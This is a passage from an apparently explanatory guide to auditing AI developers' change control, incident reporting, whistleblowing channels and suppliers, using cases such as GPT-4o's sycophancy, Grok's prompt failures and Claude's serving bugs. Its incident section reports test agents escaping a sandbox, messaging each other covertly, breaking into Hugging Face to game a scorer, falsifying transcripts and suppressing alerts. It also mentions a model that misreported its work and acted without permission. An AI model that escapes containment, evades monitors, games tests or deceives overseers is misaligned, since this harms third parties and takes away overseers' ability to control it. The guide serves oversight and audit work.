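The routine works well when a change has few effects beyond the part that changed, as when an engineer corrects the tax rate on an invoice and can name every screen that shows it. It works less well for system prompts. The model reads an added sentence before every conversation, so the engineer can't list the answers it will alter.

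Short edits to a prompt can change a model's answers to many questions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that, in the newspaper's tests, xAI's updates to its chatbot Grok had moved its answers to the political right on more than half of the questions by July 11, 2025. Most of these updates were simple changes to the prompt.

Changes to training can also spread beyond their target. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures to a reward that favoured such answers and was meant for one optional personality, Nerdy. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. But during training, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers that did not use the personality, so an impact assessment that listed only Nerdy users as affected would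 have been wrong.

A model's behaviour can also change when its weights and prompt stay the same. A new safety filter blocks different requests, and a router may send a question to another model or server. A new tool lets the model do things it could previously only describe. The software that runs the model for customers also affects its output. Different teams often maintain these parts and keep separate logs, so the auditors first have to find all the logs.

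### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes. One used customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, and others involved memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

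Before the launch, the standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favorable results and launched the update. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

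OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but no pre-deployment test measured it. The approval rules were also weak, because OpenAI used its tests of deception and hallucination more to track progress than to block launches. An auditor could have found both gaps before April by listing the published principles and asking which test covered each one and what happened if the model failed it.

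OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. Auditors can check whether a company acts on a promise like this by looking for a launch it stopped. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) describes one, based on a report in the Wall Street Journal. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model planned for October because it was sometimes dishonest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is good evidence that OpenAI applies the rule to releases with a new version number, but auditors would still need to check whether unnumbered updates, like the one in April 2025, are held to the same rule.

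### Two failures of Grok's prompt

In May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's explanation that someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. That person got around xAI's review process for prompt changes.

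So the control existed, but an employee could bypass it. xAI should have known this already. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* notes that the company had blamed a February incident on an unauthorised prompt change by a former OpenAI employee. An auditor could then have asked an engineer to try to release a harmless edit without review. If the edit had gone live, xAI would have learned of the weakness before May.

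xAI responded in May by publishing Grok's prompts, promising further checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and setting up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced this to an update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 to code that ran before the bot. The update unexpectedly added a set of old instructions to the ones Grok received. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. When a post was extremist, Grok's reply could be too. The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off.

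xAI did test Grok's prompt. A longer text of its statement, which the website *Groks instructies* reproduces, describes tests of each new model, then of the model together with the bot's prompt and tools. The statement does not mention any test of the July 7 update. Whatever tests xAI ran, they did not catch that an update to other code would change the prompt. The impact assessment was either absent or insufficient.

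xAI's explanation may also be incomplete. PolitiFact reports that over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had deliberately told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company's statement leaves out that edit. An internal auditor could settle the question by running the July 8 system with the deliberate edit, with the old instructions, and with both.

### Faults in the systems around Claude

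In August and September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three faults in how the company served the models. Anthropic had not changed the weights on purpose or edited a prompt.

From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers raised the share, which reached 16% two days later. A separate error in the settings for one type of chip occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

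A workaround had hidden the remaining fault for months. Engineers added it in December 2024 because a bug sometimes dropped the most likely next word. In August 2025 they removed it, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed the deeper fault. Change records should therefore state why each workaround exists and what to test before removing it. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a workaround of this kind, an instruction telling the model not to mention goblins.

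Anthropic's tests were not sensitive enough to catch the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also lacked a clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the load change, but staff did not immediately see the link. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the affected conversations. Detailed user reports helped Anthropic find the bugs, according to the incident log in its *Model output quality* (2025).

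Anthropic responded by planning continuous quality tests on its live systems. But in spring 2026, users complained again, this time about the coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* found three causes in the product around the model:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Users preferred better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
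- On March 26, it tried to let users resume idle sessions faster by deleting old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things. Engineers fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of Claude's answers. A later test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

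The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Many staff were using a different version of the tool from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. The prompt line had also gone through weeks of testing, but the tests were too narrow. Anthropic found the drop only when it removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests.

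Anthropic has since promised to run broad tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, have more staff use the public version, and gradually release changes that could make the model less capable. These promises are easy to audit. For example, each prompt change should have test results for every model that receives it.

### A minimum test and approver for each change

The example developer's policy requires more testing for "significant" changes but doesn't define "significant". The auditors report this as a design defect. The head of product engineering then writes the following rules, and the auditors review them without choosing the details.

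| Change | Minimum test before release | Approver |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of the weights | Short safety test; behaviour tests, including one for sycophancy; comments from expert testers | Head of evaluations |
| System prompt | Behaviour tests on every model that receives the prompt, with and without each new line | Product lead from another team |
| Safety filter | Known attacks and harmless requests, on every product | Head of safeguards |
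| Routing | Requests sent through every route, to see which model and filter handle them | Head of infrastructure |
| Tools and permissions | Trial in a sandbox; review of everything the model could reach | Chief security officer |
| Serving software | The same prompts on the old and new versions, on each type of chip | Engineer from another infrastructure team |
| Default settings, such as computing per answer | Short safety test and quality tests at the new setting | Head of evaluations |

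If the approver's own team made the change, another executive approves it. When several changes go out together, the team also tests the combination, which might have helped OpenAI in April 2025.

Emergencies need a separate rule. OpenAI was right to edit its prompt on a Sunday night without waiting for a week of tests. At the example developer, staff can release an urgent fix if a second person agrees, but they must log it at once and run the tests they skipped within a day. The auditors count these fixes, because a team that has an emergency every week is probably avoiding the normal process.

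### When to repeat the safety evaluations

The short safety test consists of the 100 cyber tasks from the last full evaluation, plus a set of harmful requests. The company repeats the full safety evaluations before releasing a change if any of these conditions applies:

- The model gets a new kind of tool, or at least twice as much computing per answer.
- The change removes or weakens a safeguard on any product.
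- Further training covers a field in the safety framework, such as biology or computer security.
- The score on the cyber tasks is at least three points higher than at the last full evaluation.

The final condition has to compare the score with the last full evaluation because small changes add up. Suppose the model completed 15 of 100 tasks in that evaluation, and each of four later updates adds two. If engineers compare each update only with the one before, no rise reaches three points, yet the model ends up at 23%, above the 20% threshold. Under the company's rule, the second update triggers a full evaluation because the score has risen four points, to 19%. Chance can move a score on 100 tasks by three points, so the company will repeat some evaluations unnecessarily and may miss a real rise, but the other conditions don't depend on the score.

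The published frameworks are less specific. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's SB 53 and the EU Code. The framework says that risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life, including after deployment. OpenAI commits more firmly to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions may invalidate that reasoning. Auditors could turn each recorded condition into a question on the change request form. For example, if the reasoning assumes that the model can't browse the web, adding a browsing tool invalidates it. OpenAI also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, partly because better supporting software may bring out more. This is a good reason to retest a model when it gets new tools.

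Anthropic's triggers depend mainly on how capable or risky a whole model has become. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. In May 2026 it also refined its rules for updating a single model's risk assessment between regular reports. A routing error that let requests skip a filter might not set off triggers like these, because the model would be no more capable than before. Ordinary change control would be more likely to catch the error. Anthropic's 2024 security plans, which it described as non-binding, included mandatory review of production code and a security review of infrastructure changes.

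### How many changes to sample

The auditors can't examine all 600 changes in detail, so they check a random sample. They count a change as a failure if it lacks a required test, approval or record.

Suppose a share *p* of all changes are failures. A change picked at random is then sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that probability is 5% or less, a sample without failures would be a surprising stroke of luck, and the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*. The sample must therefore satisfy:

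*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the auditors need to sample 59 changes. For 1%, they need 299. At three hours per change, the smaller sample takes 177 hours and the larger one takes 897, more than the whole audit of weight security. The formula assumes a very long log, but this one has only 600 entries, so 56 changes would be enough at 5% and 235 at 1%. The saving at 5% is too small to matter.

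The auditors sample 59 of the 600 changes. Even if all 59 were sound, as many as 29 of the 600 could still be failures, and a single failure could leave a product without its classifier. The auditors therefore also check all 35 changes that weakened a safeguard or gave a model a new tool.

Of the 59 changes in the sample, 58 pass. The other is an edit to a system prompt, which the team had tested on a model that the product no longer used. With one failure, the auditors can say only that the failure rate is below about 7.8%, or roughly 47 changes a year. They could have supported the 5% claim despite one failure if they had planned for it and drawn 93 changes. They can't keep adding changes until the result looks better, because that would make a favourable result too likely.

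The auditors check all six major releases, because six is too few for sampling to be useful. Checking them all shows exactly how many went wrong that year. If all six were clean and were treated as a sample of the company's usual practice, they would support only the claim that its failure rate is below 39%.

### Finding changes that nobody logged

A change that is missing from the log can't appear in any sample of it, however large. The unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 might have been such a change. To find unlogged changes, auditors have to start from the live systems and work back to the log.

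At the example developer, a program saves a description of each live product every hour for 13 weeks. Each description includes the fingerprint of the weights, the versions of the filter and serving software, the routing rules, the model's tools and permissions, and the default settings. It also includes the system prompt exactly as the model receives it, because other code can add lines to the approved prompt, as happened to Grok in July.

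The time between checks also matters. Grok's old instructions were live for 16 of the 168 hours in a week, so a single check at a random time that week would have had about a 10% chance of catching them. Publishing prompts lets outsiders help with this work, though they see only what the company publishes. When xAI changed Grok 4's prompt later that July, Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, could point readers to the public record of the edit.

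The auditors find 158 differences between one hour and the next, and match 150 of them to entries in the log. Five of the other eight are emergency fixes that staff forgot to record, and two are automatic updates by a cloud supplier. The last is an edit by a product manager, who used an old administration page that skips the review. The edit removed a line telling the model to ask before deleting a customer's files. The auditors report this as a major finding. The head of product engineering restores the line the same day and closes the page.

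They also look for logged changes that are missing from the live systems. According to one entry, engineers installed a repaired classifier on every server, but one group is still running the old version.

A routing error may affect too few requests to show up in these comparisons, so the auditors also send test requests. They calculate how many they need with the formula for sampling changes. For a 95% chance of detecting an error that affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's did at first, they need 373. Each request has to start a new conversation, because once a conversation had reached the wrong server, Anthropic's router tended to keep sending it there. Four of the 373 requests reach the servers with the old classifier, which suggests those servers handle about 1% of the traffic.

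## Auditing incident handling, near-miss reporting and escalation

The product manager's unreviewed edit removed an instruction for one of the example developer's models to ask before deleting a customer's files. If the model then deleted files that somebody needed, that was an incident, meaning an event in which a model or a failed control causes harm or lets a person or a model do something the company forbids. If no customer lost anything, it was a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

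The auditors follow events like this from detection to repair. Staff have to notice the event, judge how serious it is, tell someone who can act, stop the harm, notify the authorities if the law requires it, and then find and fix the cause. All the developer's figures are illustrative.

### Why a low count proves little

The incident log for the last quarter contains 12 incidents and 2 near misses. Near misses should outnumber incidents, because other controls stop most failures before they do harm. The low share of near misses therefore suggests that staff left events unreported, rather than that little went wrong. Records at BP's Texas City refinery showed the same pattern before the explosion.

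Industry-wide counts are just as ambiguous. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. The other developers may have had no escapes, or may have chosen not to disclose them.

The auditors therefore look for events in records that don't depend on anyone filing a report. They search customer support tickets for phrases such as "without asking" and "someone else's data". They read a random sample of the monitoring alerts that staff closed as false alarms or expected behaviour. With the general counsel's agreement, they also search shared work channels in the company's chat for remarks like "did anyone else see this?" They don't read private messages, since doing so could be unlawful and would make people more guarded.

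The search turns up 21 events, and only 6 of them are in the log. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from this kind of overlap between two counts, and auditors can do the same with events:

Estimated total = 14 × 21 ÷ 6 = 49

The log contains 6 of the 21 events that the search found, and it probably contains a similar share of all events. The 14 logged events would then imply a total of about 49, with about 70% missing from the log. This method assumes that the two counts are independent, but a dramatic event is more likely to appear in both, which makes the estimate of 49 too low. Of the 15 unlogged events that the search found, 11 are near misses.

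### What makes people report

Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers in the United States have been able to report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), punishes violations. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

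Pilots have a selfish reason to report near misses, and their reports go to someone with no power over their careers. An AI developer can copy both features, though anonymity is harder to protect in a research group of eight people, where everyone knows who ran the experiment. Researchers may also worry more about a two-week stop to their project than about a penalty.

The example developer's auditors ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they saw an event last year that they didn't report, and why. They check whether people who filed reports learned the outcome, and compare those people's performance ratings before and after reporting. They also file a report themselves to time the form, which takes 25 minutes and requires the name of a "responsible employee". That field would discourage anyone from reporting a colleague or themselves, and the head of incident response agrees to remove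 it. The auditors tell the board to expect the number of reports to rise, and advise against rewarding any manager for a low number.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox to contain them. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. OpenAI published this sequence of events in a technical report on August 26 (times are in UTC):

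| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through a service that supplies software packages | Around this time, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | Probed the research network | An alert went off; responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
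| July 4–5 | Overloaded the package service | Responders found that agents had administrator control, took the service offline and opened a security incident |
| July 7 | | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
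| July 19 | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems | An alert went off at 12:03; responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| July 20 | | OpenAI and Hugging Face found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials |
| July 21 | | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly |

By June 27, more than a week before the evaluations restarted, responders knew that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board on July 5 and 6, when they were deciding what to repair.

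Hugging Face, by contrast, detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help, as KQED reported.

OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It has since extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but an alert alone would not have been enough, since OpenAI had one on June 27, two weeks before the attack, and let the run continue.

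### The outside investigation and California's lawsuit

At OpenAI's invitation, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

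The investigators took no payment, although they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR stated that no redactions affected its conclusions beyond those noted in the report. METR also admitted being aware that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, called the terms too restrictive and asked for the kind of access that US air-crash investigators have.

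The more important limit for an auditor is that the scope excluded how OpenAI investigated the incident and what it planned to fix. The public account of who noticed what inside OpenAI therefore comes almost entirely from the company's own report.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, disputes parts of that account. On November 16, 2026, he sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaping agents for weeks and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these events, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation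 and court orders to change OpenAI's practices.

The complaint and OpenAI's report also differ on how the company learned of the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it found out only when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's report, the company's own alert on July 19 started the investigation, and it made the connection the next day when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials. The difference is smaller than it appears, because OpenAI's alert concerned its own systems and the company needed Hugging Face's answer to recognise the larger incident. Dated messages between the companies would resolve the remaining difference.

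Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has been transparent and has engaged constructively with the state. These are allegations for a court to decide. An internal auditor could start with the gap between 80 and 27 by asking for the full list of events, how severe each was rated, and why it was or wasn't published.

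### Detection and classification

To test detection, the example developer's auditors use an agent's account to request a forbidden website from each research environment. An alert appears in 12 of 14 clusters. The auditors also check whether agents can interfere with the alarms. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint notes that OpenAI reported in October that it had found internal agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The alerts should therefore go to a system that the agents can't reach.

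*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites testimony to Congress from METR and similar organisations that many frontier developers rely mainly on AI monitors, or on instructions in prompts, to control models under test. When the auditors test an AI monitor, they include some events that it has missed before, so that the test covers more than what it is good at finding.

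To test classification, the auditors write short descriptions of ten past events, omitting the outcomes, and ask three on-call employees to rate them separately. One description is of an agent leaving a note for other agents in a shared folder. Two of the employees rate it as "not an incident" because nothing broke, but the third, who works on alignment, rates it as serious. OpenAI concluded from its own case that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety and security incidents.

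The developer's scale rates incidents only by the harm they caused, so every near miss gets the lowest rating and never reaches an executive. The auditors recommend adding a second rating for the harm an incident could have caused.

### Escalation, containment and a timed exercise

Auditors can test escalation by recording when each person in the chain learned of each serious event. They can test containment by measuring the time from the first alert until the activity stopped. On July 19, OpenAI's responders took at least 5 hours and 34 minutes after the first alert to stop the activity. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets.

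Real incidents are too rare and varied for auditors to measure reliably how fast a team responds, so they also simulate one. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, they run a harmless program in a test cluster that imitates an AI agent trying to escape. Outside the audit team, only the chief security officer knows about the exercise, and can call it off if staff are about to shut down a live product or contact the police.

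| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The program starts |
| 02:02 | An alert appears |
| 02:11 | The on-call engineer reads it |
| 02:50 | The engineer rates it as serious |
| 05:40 | The engineer reaches the head of research |
| 05:46 | The run stops |

The engineer read this alert within nine minutes, compared with 61 hours in the weight security audit. But stopping the run took nearly four hours, and the company's target is one. The engineer believed that only the head of research, who was asleep, could stop an evaluation, and the written procedure didn't say who could. The auditors report this as a design defect. The company then gives on-call staff the power to pause any run and promises that nobody will be blamed for a pause that proves unnecessary.

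Staff may also declare an incident contained too early. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by July 23, then found another version still running on July 29. After each serious incident, the auditors therefore search for anything similar that is still running, and check who approved any restart and what that person knew.

### Deadlines for telling the authorities

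The example developer has to follow three sets of reporting rules. Two are the reporting sections of California's SB 53 (reproduced by Counsel Stack) and New York's RAISE Act (published by the New York State Senate). The RAISE Act is not yet in force.

| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
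| RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident", the term SB 53 also uses | 72 hours after the company determines that one occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU Code | Serious incidents involving the model | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | EU AI Office |

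Both state laws also require a company to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The final New York law aligns some key definitions with California's but differs from California's law elsewhere (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so the auditors check each law's definitions separately.

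The attack on Hugging Face shows how differently these rules can treat the same event. Suppose the company discovered the incident on July 20, when it linked the attack to its own agents.

KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because nobody was hurt, there was no catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's trigger for deception makes this less certain, because it does not require an injury and its exception covers only tests designed to provoke deception, whereas ExploitGym measures skill at exploiting software. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. A lawyer would also have to decide whether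 the behaviour showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. If it did, the report was due by August 4.

If the same thing happened in July 2027 with the RAISE Act in force, and it met New York's definition, the deadline would be July 23. It could be earlier, because the 72 hours start when a company knows enough to believe an incident has occurred, even if nobody has formally declared one.

The attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code, which would make a report due by July 25. The company might argue that it doesn't have to report because the research model was never on the market, but a version of the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

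OpenAI's public disclosure on July 21 came before all these dates, but a blog post does not replace a required report. KQED reports that the company also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

For each serious event, the example developer's auditors find the earliest record showing that someone knew enough for the reporting period to begin, then compare its date with the filing date. If the company decided not to report, they look for a dated legal explanation. They also check that each Californian report includes the required date, reason the event qualifies, short description, and statement of whether the event involved internal use of a model. The company can amend the report later, so an unfinished investigation doesn't justify missing the deadline. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, which removes one reason for not reporting.

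### Causes and repairs

OpenAI's first repairs, on July 5 and 6, blocked the routes that agents had used to take over the package service. Within two days, agents had found a different flaw and regained internet access. The repairs fixed the software weakness but did not address why the agents kept looking for flaws.

OpenAI later found some of those reasons. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Earlier training had also rewarded models when they got results by exploiting their surroundings. A cause analysis that stopped at "unknown software flaw" would have missed both reasons.

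METR has proposed that an independent investigation of such causes examine whether the behaviour came from particular training runs and whether the planned remedies would reliably address it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so a company would need temporary controls in the meantime.

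For each cause analysis, the example developer's auditors ask whether removing the stated cause would have prevented the event, and why earlier warnings did not prevent it. In 9 of the 12 logged incidents, the stated cause is "human error", which does not identify anything the company could change. To test the repairs, the auditors recreate the conditions of five incidents on a test system. One incident recurs because engineers fixed the product in which it occurred but not another product that uses the same code.

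### The dismissals at OpenAI

Escalation can also mean telling someone outside the company, which is risky for employees when the rules are unclear. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

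The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may have good reasons to protect sensitive information even from an evaluator it trusts, but it may also use a confidentiality rule against people who embarrass it. An internal auditor should examine the reporting channel and leave the employment dispute to lawyers.

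The auditor would first check whether a rule written before the messages were sent defined who could tell METR what, and then whether staff used the channel as the rule intended. If 20 employees had sent similar material to evaluators and the company disciplined only three, the auditor would ask what distinguished those three. To see whether the channel is protected, the auditor would find out who decided on the dismissals and whether the researchers had criticised any of those people. The auditor would also count the messages staff sent to evaluators before and after October 9. A drop would be some evidence of a chilling effect, though the number could also fall because a project had ended.

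The answers matter more as evaluators become more closely involved. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on the day of the lawsuit that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. These evaluators will depend on staff who know what they are allowed to say.

### Whistleblower duties under SB 53

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for disclosing information if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law's rules for frontier developers, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer also may not use a policy or contract to prevent such disclosures. The protection covers reports to the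 attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

Outside evaluators such as METR aren't on that list, so an employee who takes a concern to one may have less protection than an employee who goes straight to the state. This is another reason for companies to write clear rules for reporting concerns to evaluators.

Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and inform officers and directors at least once a quarter. The auditors first confirm which duties apply to their company. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that, as of late January 2026, OpenAI was the only developer publicly known to count as large.

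The example developer's auditors read its employment contracts, confidentiality agreements and severance terms for clauses that would forbid a protected report. They check whether all 140 covered employees received notice of these rights and find that 31 did not, mostly because they had moved into safety work from other teams. Then, with the general counsel's knowledge, the auditors submit an invented concern through the anonymous channel. An investigator replies in two days, but the first monthly update never arrives, because the system deletes anonymous messages after 14 days and the investigator then cannot write back.

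## Auditing cloud, data and annotation suppliers

Some incidents begin at other companies, where the example developer has no alarms or on-call staff. Cloud providers store its model weights, and outside firms sell it data, label that data, write software it builds on and test its models before release. When its auditors audit these relationships, they must follow the Third-Party Topical Requirement, which took effect on September 15, 2026. The IIA considers a company accountable for the risks even when a supplier does the work, and it counts a supplier's subcontractors as third parties. All figures for the developer are illustrative.

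### Mapping the supply chain

The purchasing system lists 410 suppliers. The auditors add the subcontractors of the most important ones, and suppliers that never send an invoice, such as the programmers behind a free software library. For each type of supplier, they note the main risk, the contract right they would want, and the evidence they could get without that right.

| Supplier | Main risk | Contract right | Evidence without that right |
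|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Someone there reaches the weights | Logs of every time its staff open the developer's storage | Its SOC 2 report; the developer's own settings |
| Chip maker | Tampered or late hardware | Proof of origin for each delivery | Serial numbers; fingerprints of the built-in software |
| Data seller | Data that it had no right to sell, or that someone altered | Records of where each file came from | Samples compared with public originals |
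| Annotation firm and its subcontractors | Leaked training methods; careless labels | Inspection of subcontractors and payroll | Logs of the labelling tool; a relabelled sample |
| Software library | A malicious update | Usually none, because free software rarely comes with a negotiated contract | Public code; a list of installed versions |
| Contractor with early access to models | Someone there shares the access | Names of all users; power to cut them off at once | The developer's own login records |

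The example developer rents its chips, so it can question the chip maker only through its cloud provider.

### Breaches that began at a supplier

OpenAI used the analytics firm Mixpanel to study how people used its API website. In November 2025, hackers got into Mixpanel with a phishing text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy of the affected data on November 25, more than two weeks after detecting the attack. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), published the next day, lists names, email addresses and approximate locations among the exposed data, but no passwords or conversations. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and announced stricter security requirements for all its suppliers. In December it clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users,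 whom it had already notified.

The harm was limited, but an auditor would ask why a firm that measured website use needed customers' names. An auditor would also check whether the contract sets separate deadlines for reporting a breach and handing over the affected data, because even after a prompt warning, the developer needs that data to know which customers to notify.

The next case involved several suppliers, including LiteLLM, a software library that lets a program send requests to many different AI models. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that LiteLLM's release system ran a security scanner called Trivy without specifying a version, so it accepted new ones. A corrupted version of Trivy ran and could read the passwords for publishing LiteLLM. On March 24, 2026, the attackers used those passwords to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed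 online for about 40 minutes. The attack affected more than 2,500 organisations, according to the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026).

One of them was Mercor, which recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the breach put personal data and the customers' training methods at risk. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, and a class action affecting more than 40,000 people followed.

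Trivy was three steps up a developer's supply chain. Auditors can't examine companies that far up the chain, but they can check how their own company installs updates. LiteLLM now plans to wait before adopting new versions of the software it uses. At the example developer, a seven-day wait would have kept out both malicious versions, although urgent security fixes would need an exception.

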